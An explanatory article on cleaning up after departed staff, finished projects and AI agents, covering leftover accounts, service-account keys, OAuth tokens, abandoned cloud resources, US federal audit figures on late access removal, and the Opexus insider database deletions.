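# Cleaning up after departed staff, finished projects and AI agents

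## What departing staff and finished projects leave behind

Offboarding is everything an organization does when a person, a contractor or a computer system stops working for it. It includes final pay, a returned laptop and a handover meeting. The technical part, deprovisioning, means closing accounts, cancelling keys, removing permissions and shutting down the machines and storage that the person or project used. An organization that neglects deprovisioning leaves people who no longer work there with access to its systems, and often keeps paying for computers that do nothing.

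Closing a departed person's own account is only part of the job, because programs also need to prove their identity. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses instead of a person. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes service accounts, keys, tokens, bots and automated agents under that name in *We are fixing the wrong problem in non-human identity security*. OWASP, a foundation known for its ranked lists of software security risks, put "improper offboarding" first in its 2025 list of risks from non-human identities, according to Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10*. The ranking calls for some caution because experts from security companies, including Astrix, produced the list, according to Skverer (2025) in *Introducing the OWASP NHI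 Top 10*, and these companies have something to sell. Audits that count the accounts still open after people leave provide firmer evidence.

### One engineer's leavings

Suppose an engineer named Ruth resigns from a mid-sized company after four years. She had built a small reporting system that runs every night on a rented machine. It collects the day's sales figures, turns them into a report and puts it in online storage, where the finance team picks it up in the morning. She had also rented a second machine for an experiment and then lost interest in it. She leaves on good terms, and nobody removes her access. This is what remains a month later.

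Ruth's login, which she used to read mail and open company files, still works. Changing the password might not keep her out, because she could use the password recovery feature to get back in. Google's *Maintain data security after an employee leaves*, a checklist for administrators, therefore has a separate step for removing the person's recovery email address and phone number. Even if Ruth never tries to sign in again, someone who has stolen her password could, and she is no longer around to notice a strange sign-in.

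The nightly program is a scheduled job, which a computer starts automatically at set times. On Unix systems the usual tool is cron, which dates from 1975. It reads a table in which each line gives a time and a command, and runs each command at the given time. Users can have their own tables, and Ruth's job is a line in hers. It has run every night since she left and will continue until someone deletes the line, switches off the machine or breaks something the job depends on. If it fails, the error message may well go to Ruth's old mailbox.

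That job has to access the company's storage at two in the morning, when nobody is there to type a password. So Ruth gave it a service account, a non-human identity that a program uses to log in and act. In Google Cloud, service accounts have no password and belong to a project, while staff accounts are kept in a separate directory of users. The program logs in with a key, a small file containing the private half of a cryptographic key pair. It signs a request with the private key, exchanges the signed request for a temporary access token, and can then act as the service account.

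Ruth copied the key into her script, a common practice that providers advise against. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* explains that, by default, such a key stays valid until someone deletes it. It also needs no second check at sign-in, so a stolen key is likely to work where a stolen password might not. Copies spread easily. The browser saves one in the download folder, and engineers send others to colleagues by chat or email or add them to the shared source code, which ends up on other people's laptops. Closing Ruth's login cancels none of these copies, and anyone who finds one can do whatever the service account is allowed to do.

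The two rented computers are virtual machines. Each is a share of a physical computer in a provider's data centre, but behaves like a separate computer. One runs the nightly job and the other has done nothing since the spring, but the provider charges for both. Unless Ruth set them to install security updates automatically, known but unfixed flaws also build up gradually on both every month.

The reports go into a storage bucket, a named space for files at a cloud provider that other computers can reach over the internet. Ruth gave the bucket a convenient web address under the company's name. An entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, points from that address to the provider's. A month later, anyone the bucket's settings allow can still download files from it.

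Cleaning up only half of this arrangement creates a worse danger. Microsoft describes how this happens with websites and other services on its cloud. The owner deletes a service but forgets its directory entry. A stranger finds the entry with common tools and creates a new service under the old name. Visitors who type the company's address now reach the stranger's site, and the stranger can obtain a valid security certificate for it, so the browser shows nothing wrong. Strangers can exploit abandoned buckets in the same way.

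Finally, Ruth once connected an outside app that makes slides from documents and gave it permission to read company files. Such permissions usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service access to her account at another without sharing her password. The app's maker keeps a refresh token, a long-lived credential that the app exchanges for short-lived access. Google's checklist lists cancelling these tokens as a separate step from changing the password. According to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a software vendor's summary of Google's rules, a password change ends a refresh token only if it covers Gmail. Other tokens last until someone revokes them, they go unused for six months, or they reach one of a few other limits. Ruth's app has access to files but not mail, so it can still read company files a month after she leaves, even if her password has been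 changed.

A break-in at the hosting company Vercel in April 2026 shows how much access one such permission can give, although nothing suggests that the employee had left. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the firm's AI office software with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. An intruder in Context.ai's systems probably stole the stored tokens, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's account, moved from there into internal systems and read settings that customers had stored, which could include keys and database passwords. Context.ai had shut the product down by then, but only after the theft. Vercel also warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their whole account, would not remove the risk, and that they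 had to replace the exposed secrets first because these might still open other systems.

This kind of access ends when somebody cancels the key (revocation) or when a set time passes without renewal (expiry). Spotify's *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026) announced that outside apps would now lose access to a listener's account after six months and have to ask the listener to sign in again. That is the right outcome for a forgotten app, but Google Cloud advises against expiry dates on keys that live business systems use, because a key that lapses unnoticed can cause an outage. If Ruth's key had expired a week after she left, the finance team would have lost its report.

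### Orphaned and idle

That report is the reason to distinguish orphaned things from idle ones. A thing is orphaned when no current person answers for it, whether or not it is still useful. It is idle when it is running or in storage but doing no useful work, whether or not it has an owner. People tend to call both "abandoned", and the confusion does real damage because a thing can be orphaned, idle, both or neither.

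| | Useful | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Owned** | The payroll server, which a current administrator looks after | A test machine that a colleague means to get back to |
| **Orphaned** | Ruth's nightly job, with its key, its machine and its bucket | Ruth's second machine |

Anything that has an owner and is still useful needs no cleanup. An owned but idle machine wastes money, and one email to its owner should be enough to decide whether to keep it. Cleanup should target things that are idle and have no owner, since deleting them harms nobody.

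Cleanup is dangerous because some orphaned resources are still useful. An administrator who finds a virtual machine in a departed engineer's name, with nobody to ask about it, can't easily tell whether it produces the sales report or does nothing. If she deletes the machine that produces the report, finance has no report the next morning, and the one person who knew how to rebuild the system works somewhere else. The company goes on paying for an idle machine and leaving it exposed if she keeps it. Her incentives favour keeping machines, because a wrong deletion causes trouble at once and can be traced to her, while the harm from a forgotten machine may come years later, or never, and will probably fall on someone else.

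Google Cloud can flag service accounts that no program has used for 90 days, which helps find abandoned ones. But for about nine months of the year, it would also flag an account used only by a job that runs once a year to close the books.

The users may also be outside the organization. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* describes how the security company's researchers found about 150 Amazon storage buckets that their owners had given up, and registered the names for themselves simply by entering them in a form. Over two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, some of them for software updates and ready-made virtual machines, from networks that included government agencies, armed forces and banks. The researchers could have answered any of those requests with a malicious file. They had looked for buckets likely to have many users, so the figure isn't typical of forgotten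 buckets, and a single program that checks for updates every few minutes can generate thousands of requests even if nobody needs the result. Still, other people's computers were requesting software from buckets that the former owners evidently thought were no longer needed.

### The five steps of a cleanup

Any cleanup, after a person or after a project, has to get through the same five steps:

1. Notice that something ended.
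2. List what it left.
3. Decide what is still needed.
4. Remove the rest.
5. Check that it is gone.

Ruth's resignation is easy to notice because she wrote a letter and the personnel department has a date for it. The end of her experiment is harder to notice because she just stopped thinking about it, on no particular day. Many projects end this way.

Listing depends on an inventory that records what exists, who owns it and what it is for. Without one, somebody has to search. A search for Ruth's name will find her login and perhaps the virtual machines, but it can easily miss the service account because that belongs to a project. Google Cloud also reports usage by project, so the searcher must already know which projects to check.

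The sales report is at risk when someone decides whether a key is still needed. Because that decision can be wrong, Google Cloud recommends disabling a key as soon as nobody seems to need it, and deleting it only once that is certain. An administrator can re-enable a disabled key if someone turns out to need it.

The directory entry should be removed before the bucket to prevent the takeover Microsoft describes. Microsoft recommends including "Remove DNS entry" in the required checks whenever a team retires a service. It is also easy to remove the wrong thing. If someone deletes Ruth's script, the key inside it remains valid, and every other copy of the key still works.

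A failed removal looks the same as a successful one until someone tests it, for example by trying the old key to see whether it still works or looking up the old web address to see whether it still leads anywhere. Microsoft recommends regularly reviewing directory entries to confirm that each one points to something that exists and that the organization owns.

Failure at any one step leaves something running, and the chances of failure compound. If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 77% of the time (0.95^5). The company would then miss more than a fifth of what it should have removed, and that share is its miss rate. The backlog is all the orphaned items that exist at a given moment, and it grows whenever new ones arrive faster than anyone clears the old.

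### The same leavings from AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and computers. A person sets the goal, such as putting a website online, and the agent chooses and carries out the steps, sometimes with nobody watching.

Agents can create every item on Ruth's list. Cloudflare (2026), a company that runs websites and networks for others, announced in April that agents could open an account, obtain a key, buy a web address and put a program online. A person has to accept the terms of service, and may have to approve a step or add a payment method. Other companies can use the same arrangement to order storage buckets for their users, or sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where an agent can run code. An agent can create a scheduled job with one command on any machine where it has permission to do so. An agent that a user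 has connected to company files is itself an outside app with permission to read them. The Context.ai product in the Vercel case was a workspace for AI agents.

The companies that let agents open accounts have set some limits. The payments company Stripe, Cloudflare's partner in the scheme, caps an agent's spending at 100 dollars a month with any one provider unless the user raises it. This limits the bill but not the number of free resources an agent can leave behind. Automatic expiry goes further. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque) describes accounts that an agent can open without signing up and that Cloudflare deletes after 60 minutes unless a person claims them, so nobody has to notice, list or make a decision about an unclaimed account. A claimed account becomes permanent, along with any databases the agent attached to it, and someone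 then has to take it through all five steps.

Ruth resigned once and gave notice, but an AI agent may finish several tasks in a day, and each can leave behind a login, a key or a machine. Even if cleanup missed only a small share of these, a large backlog could build up. Organizations have been cleaning up after people and projects for decades, and there is a record of how often each step fails, why, and what has reduced the failures. The question is what we can predict from it about cleaning up after AI agents.

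## How a departure is supposed to close a person's accounts, and how often it does not

Closing the login of someone who has left is the best-documented kind of cleanup and one of the easiest. An organization that often fails to do this is unlikely to do better with departed staff's keys and rented machines. Most of the published figures come from the US government, where inspectors general, the independent watchdogs of federal agencies, check whether departed staff still have access. Companies run similar checks but seldom publish the results.

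### From the personnel office to the last application

In a well-run organization, Ruth's manager or the personnel office enters her last day in the personnel system. The system sends that date to the central directory, a database of staff logins such as Microsoft's Active Directory, which disables her login at the set time. Her account and files stay where they are, so a colleague can still retrieve something from them.

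The change then has to reach the applications Ruth used, which commonly happens in one of two ways. The first is single sign-on, where an application keeps no password for Ruth. It sends her to the directory to log in, and lets her in if the directory confirms who she is. Once the directory has disabled her login, she can't start a new session. But if she logged in to the application that morning, it may not check with the directory again until that session expires, which can take from minutes to weeks depending on the settings.

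The other way is for the directory to send the application an instruction to deactivate the account inside it, often in a standard format called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). The application has to support the format, and somebody has to set up each application's connection separately. Many companies use both methods, because single sign-on alone leaves a dormant account containing whatever files and keys Ruth created in it.

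Some applications aren't connected to the directory. Ruth may have a separate password for an old accounting program or a supplier's website, and she may know the shared password for the company's social media. Someone has to deal with each of these by hand, usually using a checklist that covers only what its writer knew about. If Ruth signed up for a service on her own, it probably isn't on the list.

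Account closure often fails at the first step, when a manager has to report that someone has left. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied on supervisors to request the closure of each leaver's accounts, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds*. Auditors found the same weakness across ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in its handling of identity cards, which open both doors and computer systems. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* reports that the department had no adequate way to make sure managers promptly told security officials about departures so that the officials could revoke the cards. The auditors also doubted whether managers were recording departures properly in the personnel systems.

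Employers also miss later steps in closing a person's accounts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lets some staff work on their own phones and computers, and has to remove them from that program when they leave. Treasury auditors checked 52 participants who had left between February and July 2025 and found that the IRS had failed to remove 23 of them (MeriTalk, 2026). The auditors raised this on October 1, at least two months after those people had left, and the IRS removed all 23 the next day.

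Returning equipment involves more people than closing an account. The same auditors tracked more than 32,000 laptops, phones and other items assigned to about 22,000 people who left the IRS in the spring and summer of 2025. Some managers collected laptops but never passed them to the local IT office. Some IT offices failed to send equipment on to a depot or to update the inventory, and depot staff did not always record what arrived. In November the inventory listed 1,308 items, or 4%, as unreturned. The agency then located 714 of them, so some of the missing items were probably just recorded wrongly. In April 2026 it still could not find the other 594, and nobody had erased the data on them, which could include taxpayers' information.

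Because people forget to report departures, some organizations also disable accounts automatically. ICE ran a script that disabled any account with no login for more than 45 days. It should have disabled every account that a supervisor forgot, but Nextgov reports that auditors found 25 departed people whose accounts were still open at least 45 days after they left. Either the script missed these accounts or a person or program had logged in to them since. Any rule based on inactivity has this second weakness, because it never disables the account of a former employee who keeps logging in.

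### How fast is fast enough

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. Two of its entries deal with departures. AC-2, on managing accounts, requires an organization to notify the people who manage accounts when a user leaves, transfers or no longer needs access. PS-4, on the end of employment, requires it to disable the person's access, cancel their credentials and recover security-related property. PS-4 also requires the organization to keep access to the information that the person controlled, which is one reason to disable an account before deleting it. Both entries leave the organization to set its own deadlines.

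DHS requires that access be removed "immediately", although its plan for identity cards allows 18 hours. Other organizations allow a day or more. In a few industries, such as electricity supply, a missed deadline can lead to a fine. For a federal agency, the usual penalty is an unfavourable audit.

An immediate deadline makes sense as a goal, but a process that starts with a supervisor's request can hardly meet it. The deadline also makes audits harder to interpret, because an account closed the next morning and one left open for a year both count as violations.

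### What the auditors counted

The most informative of the DHS audits covered Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles visas and naturalization. According to HSToday, the DHS inspector general drew a statistical sample from everyone who left the agency in fiscal year 2021. Of the 297 people sampled, 98 still had access to the network more than 24 hours after leaving, and 48 of them kept it for at least 22 days. If this was a simple random sample, the share of all departing staff that year whose access was removed late was probably between 28% and 38%.

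The result for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) looks much worse but is less well supported. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023) reports that 75% of the accounts examined were still active after the person's last workday, but does not give the number examined.

| Access examined | Leavers examined | What counted as a failure | Failures | Reported by |
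|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCIS network | 297 people | Access more than 24 hours after departure | 98 (33%), of which 48 lasted at least 22 days | HSToday |
| FEMA accounts | Number not given | Account active after the last workday | 75% | DHS Office of Inspector General |
| ICE systems | 190 people | Access after the last day | 159 (84%), of which 25 lasted at least 45 days | Nextgov |
| DHS identity cards | 137,375 cardholders | Card not revoked within 18 hours | 22% late, 27% possibly never | FEDagent |
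| IRS personal devices | 52 people | Still in the program when auditors checked | 23 (44%) | MeriTalk |

The ICE and USCIS audits measured different things, so their failure rates of 84% and 33% can't be compared directly. An account closed on the morning after a person's last day would count as a failure at ICE and FEMA but would pass at USCIS.

Comparing only the long delays is fairer. At USCIS, 48 of 297 people (16%) still had access at least 22 days after leaving. At ICE, 25 of 190 (13%) still had it after at least 45 days. By then the ordinary process had evidently missed these accounts. A miss rate of about one in seven therefore summarizes the two audits better than either headline figure, though it is rough because there is no sign of how the auditors picked the 190 people at ICE.

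The identity card audit covers far more people, everyone known to have left DHS over four fiscal years, but its data are poor. Security officials revoked 51% of the cards on time and may never have revoked another 27%, or about 37,000 cards, each of which can stay active for up to six years. DHS disputed the exact numbers but conceded that it had failed to revoke thousands of cards. Someone may have revoked some of the 37,000 without recording it, so the true figure could be lower. But the count would miss departures that managers never recorded, and nobody had any prompt to revoke those cards. DHS may also not have withdrawn security clearances for 54% of the leavers, and for more than 53,000 people the data were too incomplete to tell.

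These figures can't be taken as rates for organizations in general, because inspectors general tend to audit where they expect to find trouble, and four of the five rows in the table come from a single department. HSToday's *DHS Components that did not Consistently Restrict Access to Systems and Information* reports that the DHS watchdog, when it later summed up its work on USCIS, FEMA and ICE, blamed weak internal controls and oversight at all three. A firm with fifty staff and one directory may do much better. But these agencies had written rules and a watchdog, and audits of DHS identity cards in 2007, 2010 and 2018 had already warned the department. Many private organizations have nothing of the kind, so it is hard to say whether the federal figures are better or worse than usual.

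The audits haven't led to quick fixes either. DHS expected to carry out all six recommendations from the identity card audit by February 2024, but its Office of Inspector General still lists all six as open. The office also lists four of the seven recommendations from the ICE audit as open, including the one about removing departed employees' access. A recommendation can stay open because an agency hasn't yet proved that it did the work, so these lists may somewhat overstate the problem.

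### People who stop working before they leave

All of these audits count from the official last day. Ruth might have taken her last three weeks as holiday. She would then have stopped needing access three weeks before the personnel system showed her as gone, but the directory, as designed, would have left her login open until then.

In 2018, 153 employees of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, stopped working some time before they retired or otherwise left. TVA did not promptly remove access to its computers or buildings for more than 44% of them, MeriTalk reports. The company had no way to signal that somebody had stopped work while still on the payroll. Its inspector general counted 33 people who left in a round of job cuts and six who left on "less than friendly" terms, and wrote that managers should have removed access immediately if they could have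 foreseen bad feeling. NIST's guidance also calls for removing access as fast as possible in such cases.

The IRS had the same problem on a far larger scale in 2025, when the government offered federal staff a deferred resignation, which let them stop working and take some months of paid leave before leaving for good. That June, nearly 21,500 IRS employees were on leave under the offer. Auditors found that about 17,000 of them, or 79%, still had access to the agency's network. More than 14,000 could still use at least one sensitive system, though none had a business reason to. At first the agency also had no policy of collecting or disabling the identity cards of people on leave, so some of them could have entered its buildings.

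A count of late removals would have shown none of this, because the personnel records still listed these people as working there. An agency could close every account within an hour of each official departure, pass an audit like the one at USCIS, and still have thousands of people with months of unneeded access. The IRS figures therefore measure something the DHS figures leave out, and averaging the two would be a mistake.

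People on paid leave may still need some access, for example to see a payslip or fill in retirement forms. A single account limited to such tasks is enough, and they don't need access to taxpayers' files.

Even the formal end of employment did not always fix the problem. All 23 people whom the IRS left in its personal-device program had taken the deferred resignation offer. This suggests that a process built for ordinary resignations may miss people who leave in an unusual way, but the evidence is weak without knowing how many of the other 29 had also taken the offer.

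A person who transfers to another office in the same organization has no last day to prompt the removal of their old access, so someone who changes jobs three times can end up with the access for all four jobs. ICE had no policy or process for working out what access a transferred person should lose, and USCIS had no adequate way of checking.

### What one open account can do

An account can stay open without anyone misusing it. The IRS gave its auditors evidence that neither the 23 people still in the personal-device program nor the former employees with missing equipment had used the agency's network after leaving. The group of 23 is small and the evidence came from the agency itself, but the result is easy to believe, because most people who leave a job don't want to get back into its systems. The public accounts of the DHS audits describe access that former staff could have used, but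 include no count of how many did.

The danger from any single forgotten login is probably small, but among thousands of them, the misuse of one is enough to cause harm. This happened in February 2025 at Opexus, a Washington company that supplies software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them.

Opexus employed twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had both pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers, among other crimes. The company's seven-year background checks missed their convictions. When Opexus learned of Sohaib's conviction, it fired both brothers in a video call on the afternoon of February 18, 2025.

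The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes what followed almost minute by minute. At about 4:50 p.m., as the call ended, Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account and shut off his virtual private network, the encrypted connection he used to reach the company's systems from home. Five minutes later he tried to get in and failed. Muneeb tried at the same time, succeeded, and told his brother that he was still connected. At 4:56 Muneeb locked other users out of a government database and deleted it. At 4:58 he deleted a DHS database. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many holding freedom-of-information records and investigators' files.

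Accounts differ on how long the deletions took. The indictment puts them all within 56 minutes, an average of one every 35 seconds, and CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* also puts them within an hour. But the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*, which announced the verdict against Sohaib, spreads them over "several hours". The indictment is more precise because it gives clock times. The longer figure may include the rest of the evening, when Muneeb was copying files and packing them into an archive until after 11 p.m.

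Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib also signed a plea agreement that day, but when the judge asked during his hearing whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he said no, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The court let prosecutors use the statement of facts he had signed, and a jury convicted him of password trafficking, illegal possession of a firearm and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. Muneeb has since tried to withdraw his plea in a series of handwritten letters, according to Sims's *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*.

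The court first set Sohaib's sentencing for September 9, 2026, when he could receive up to 21 years in prison. The Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated in July, lists one sentencing hearing, on December 16, but does not specify which brother it is for.

Opexus was clearly able to cut off a fired employee, because it cut Sohaib off almost to the minute, but it didn't do the same for his brother. The company admitted to CyberScoop that it had not handled the firings properly, and it later retrained its personnel staff. This suggests that the fault lay in the personnel work that starts the process, not in the technology. How the company overlooked one twin is not public.

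If Opexus had removed Muneeb's access at six o'clock that evening, it would have passed the 24-hour test from USCIS and met the 18-hour limit that DHS sets for identity cards, but the databases would already have been gone. A day's delay rarely matters in a friendly resignation, but an employer firing someone who can delete its customers' data has to remove that access before or during the dismissal meeting.

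Even if the account had been closed on time, the brothers, who worked remotely, would still have had their company laptops after the call. At 6:22 p.m. Muneeb plugged a storage drive into his, and in about six minutes he copied some 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles complaints of discrimination at work. Prosecutors say that over the next week he tried at least three times to get into a DHS laptop, somebody wiped both company laptops, and he drove to Texas with a government identity card. PS-4 requires an employer to recover property like this, which is difficult over a video call.

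Some of the damage began while the brothers were still allowed to log in. On February 1, more than two weeks before the firing, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the commission. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and someone then used it to read that person's email. Muneeb also copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to his own computers, though the Justice Department does not say when. Prosecutors say he tried them on airline, hotel and bank websites, and that he was still using victims' accounts more than nine months after Opexus fired him, booking a flight with a victim's air miles on December 1, 2025.

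## Service accounts, keys and tokens that belong to no one

An employer that closes every departed person's login on time still has to deal with the keys and tokens those people made for programs, such as the one in Ruth's nightly job.

### Why a key outlives the person who made it

Suppose the company disables Ruth's login on her last day. At two the next morning, her nightly job sends its signed request to the cloud provider. The provider finds the service account named in the request, checks the signature against the public half of the key, confirms that neither the key nor the account has been disabled, and issues an access token. Whenever the job uses the token, the provider looks up what the service account is allowed to do. It never checks Ruth's entry in the staff directory. It may have a log showing that she created the key, but it doesn't consult that log when it handles the request.

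Engineers want a program's credentials to work independently of any employee's account, so that a finance report doesn't fail because someone changed their password or went on holiday. But former employees who kept a copy of the credentials can also go on using them. *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), a revision of OWASP's entry on improper offboarding, gives the example of a former employee who gets in remotely with a program's credentials after the company has revoked their personal account.

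Copies of credentials make this worse. A piece of malicious software called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through packages of shared code and collected the credentials on every machine it reached. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses what it took from 6,943 machines. There were 33,185 different credentials, of which at least 3,760 still worked, and each working one was stored in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and files left over from software builds. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has an interest in large numbers, but these figures come from a real attack. Some 59% of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically, so collecting a departing employee's laptop would not recover the credentials stored on them.

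Among the leaks inside companies that GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% occurred entirely outside code, in places such as chat messages and support tickets.

Owners often remove an exposed copy of a key but forget to cancel the key itself. GitGuardian found thousands of privately run code servers and software stores that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Within weeks, about 18% of the software stores had become inaccessible, but in several cases the credentials they had exposed still worked.

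A key can also stay valid after the program that used it is gone. Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* describes a common case in which a company connects an online service to its systems for a single task, such as moving data. When the task ends, everyone forgets the service, and its access remains. Even a perfect process for departing staff would miss this access, because nobody has resigned.

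The OWASP revision also covers a case in which the account is neither orphaned nor idle. An administrator may have seen the key to a service account she doesn't own while working on something else. When she leaves, the account still has an owner and is in use, so it can stay, but its key has to be changed because she may have a copy.

Replacing a key is called rotation. Someone creates a new key, puts it everywhere the program looks for the old one, checks that everything runs, and then cancels the old one. If they miss a place, something breaks. The revision describes a team that inherits an important application from a departed developer without learning that it depends on a key. GitGuardian thinks many teams choose to "do nothing" because they can't reliably replace a key without breaking what uses it.

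Cloud providers sell services that store keys and can rotate them automatically, but few customers turn that feature on. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, found that only 0.5% of the secrets in Google's service had an automatic rotation date, and 1.5% of those in Amazon's had rotation enabled.

### How many there are

Good security practice increases the number of these accounts. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* recommends a separate identity for each application, and separate credentials for development, testing and live operation, so that a stolen credential doesn't work everywhere. A company with 100 staff and 40 programs, for example, would need 120 service accounts if each program ran in all three environments. If each account used a separate key for each of five outside services, the company would also have 600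 keys. That would be 1.2 non-human identities per person counting only the accounts, or 7.2 counting the keys as well.

Real companies report far higher ratios, but the published figures differ almost threefold. Orca gives 50 to 1, CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) gives 82 to 1, and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109 to 1. Cabra (2025) reports Entro Security's figure of 144 to 1 in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*. A GitGuardian blog post cites "some estimates" of more than 100 to 1 but gives no supporting count. All five companies sell products for controlling these identities or finding their credentials.

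They disagree largely because they count different things in different places. Orca compared users of three big cloud platforms with the roles and service accounts on those platforms. That leaves out employees with no cloud login, which raises the ratio, and separate keys and tokens, which lowers it. CyberArk's figure comes from a survey of 2,600 security decision makers at organizations with at least 500 staff. The same announcement describes machine identities as "mostly unknown and uncontrolled within organizations", so it's not clear how the respondents could have known how many their organizations had. Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 2,900 people and included AI agents among the machines.

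Entro did count, using 27 million identities in its customers' systems, but companies that buy a product for managing non-human identities probably have more of them than most. Its trend is also unclear. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) puts the ratio of non-human to human identities a year earlier at 92 to 1, a rise of about 56% since then, while Cabra puts the growth in non-human identities at 44%. Both can be right only if the number of human users fell by about 8%, which may just reflect a different set of customers.

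Non-human identities probably outnumber people by tens to one in large organizations that use many cloud services. None of the ratios shows how many of those identities belong to no one. Cabra comes closer, reporting that 7.5% of machine identities in cloud systems are between five and ten years old, while the median employee has been in the job for 3.9 years. Many of the people who set up these identities have probably left, though someone else may have taken the identities over.

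Direct evidence about departed staff is poor. Entro Security's *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025) claims that companies never revoke 91% of former employees' tokens, but it gives no sample size and doesn't explain how it identified those tokens. Orca found that 47% of organizations using Amazon's cloud had at least one outside integration whose access had gone unused for 90 days. A company with one such integration among hundreds counts the same as a company that never removes any, so this figure doesn't show how often companies fail to remove access either.

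### What the OWASP ranking measures

OWASP ranks improper offboarding first among the risks from non-human identities, but the ranking method doesn't show that it causes the most break-ins. OWASP's *ランキング基準*, a Japanese translation of its ranking criteria, lists four scores from 1 to 3: how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness, how widespread it is, how hard it is to detect, and how much technical damage it can do. Improper offboarding has the top rating on all four, so no other risk could score higher.

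OWASP's score for ease of attack assumes that the organization already has the weakness and that the attacker knows enough to use it. The damage score assumes the worst case, and the prevalence score ignores any protection already in place. OWASP also left out the likelihood of particular attacks. According to Skverer, who works at one of the five companies involved, the experts drew on data from real breaches and industry reports as well as their own experience. Their ranking is a reasonable guide to what a security team should check, but it doesn't measure how often a forgotten key leads to a break-in.

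### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian has better evidence on how slowly people cancel keys. It scans the code that programmers publish on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for passwords and keys and, where it can, tests whether they still work. Of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025. Over 64% still worked a year later, so anyone reading the code could have used them for more than three years.

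These figures imply that half the keys stop working within about 5.4 years, assuming that the same fraction of the surviving keys stops working each year. If a share S still works after t years, this half-life is t × ln 2 / −ln S. Here S is 0.64 and t is about 3.5 years, the keys' average age in January 2026, since they leaked throughout 2022. GitGuardian rounds the age to four years, which would give a half-life of 6.2 years.

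A constant rate fits the data poorly. GitGuardian also published the share of valid credentials exposed in each later year that still work. If it tested them all in January 2026, a constant rate would give roughly the same half-life in every row below.

| Year of exposure | Still valid | Average age | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 77% | 0.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 2024 | 70% | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
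| 2023 | 66% | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 2022 | 64% | 3.5 years | 5.4 years |

The half-life grows with the age of the keys. Owners apparently cancel almost a quarter of them within the first months and very few after that. The two tests of the 2022 keys show the same slowdown within a single year's keys. Those keys disappeared at about 13% a year until January 2025, but only about 9% of the remaining keys disappeared in the following year. At the slower rate, half of the keys still left would last about another eight years.

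This is probably because the keys are a mixture. Some have an owner who notices the leak and acts quickly, and once those keys stop working, most of the rest have nobody who will ever act. So five to six years is a fair summary of the whole group, but it's probably too short for keys that have already survived a year or two. Some of the pattern in the table may also come from differences between the years. About 2.5 years after exposure, 66% of the 2023 keys still worked, compared with nearly 70% of the 2022 keys, so owners may have become slightly quicker to act.

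Many of these leaked keys presumably aren't orphaned, because they still have an owner and are in use, and some come from hobby projects where nobody has much reason to care. But GitGuardian automatically emails the author when it finds a credential in public code, and it sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. Nobody gets such an email about an ordinary forgotten key on a company server, so those keys may well survive longer. GitGuardian doesn't publish how many keys it retested, and it can only test the types for which it has built a check.

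Warnings also did little in a smaller study by GitGuardian and Google. The researchers matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and found about 2,600 certificates that were still valid in September 2025. They sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, the companies that issue the certificates. These companies had been technically able to revoke the certificates all along, and they now revoked every affected one.

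### One account that 76,000 people could use

A forgotten key is more dangerous if its account is powerful, and an organization may not know which of its accounts are. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of the Department of Homeland Security, had difficulty identifying its privileged accounts when the department's inspector general audited it between October 2024 and December 2025. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that everyone on the agency's network, more than 76,000 people, could act through one highly privileged service account. Any of them could use it to change passwords, alter other people's permissions and take over accounts with access to sensitive data.

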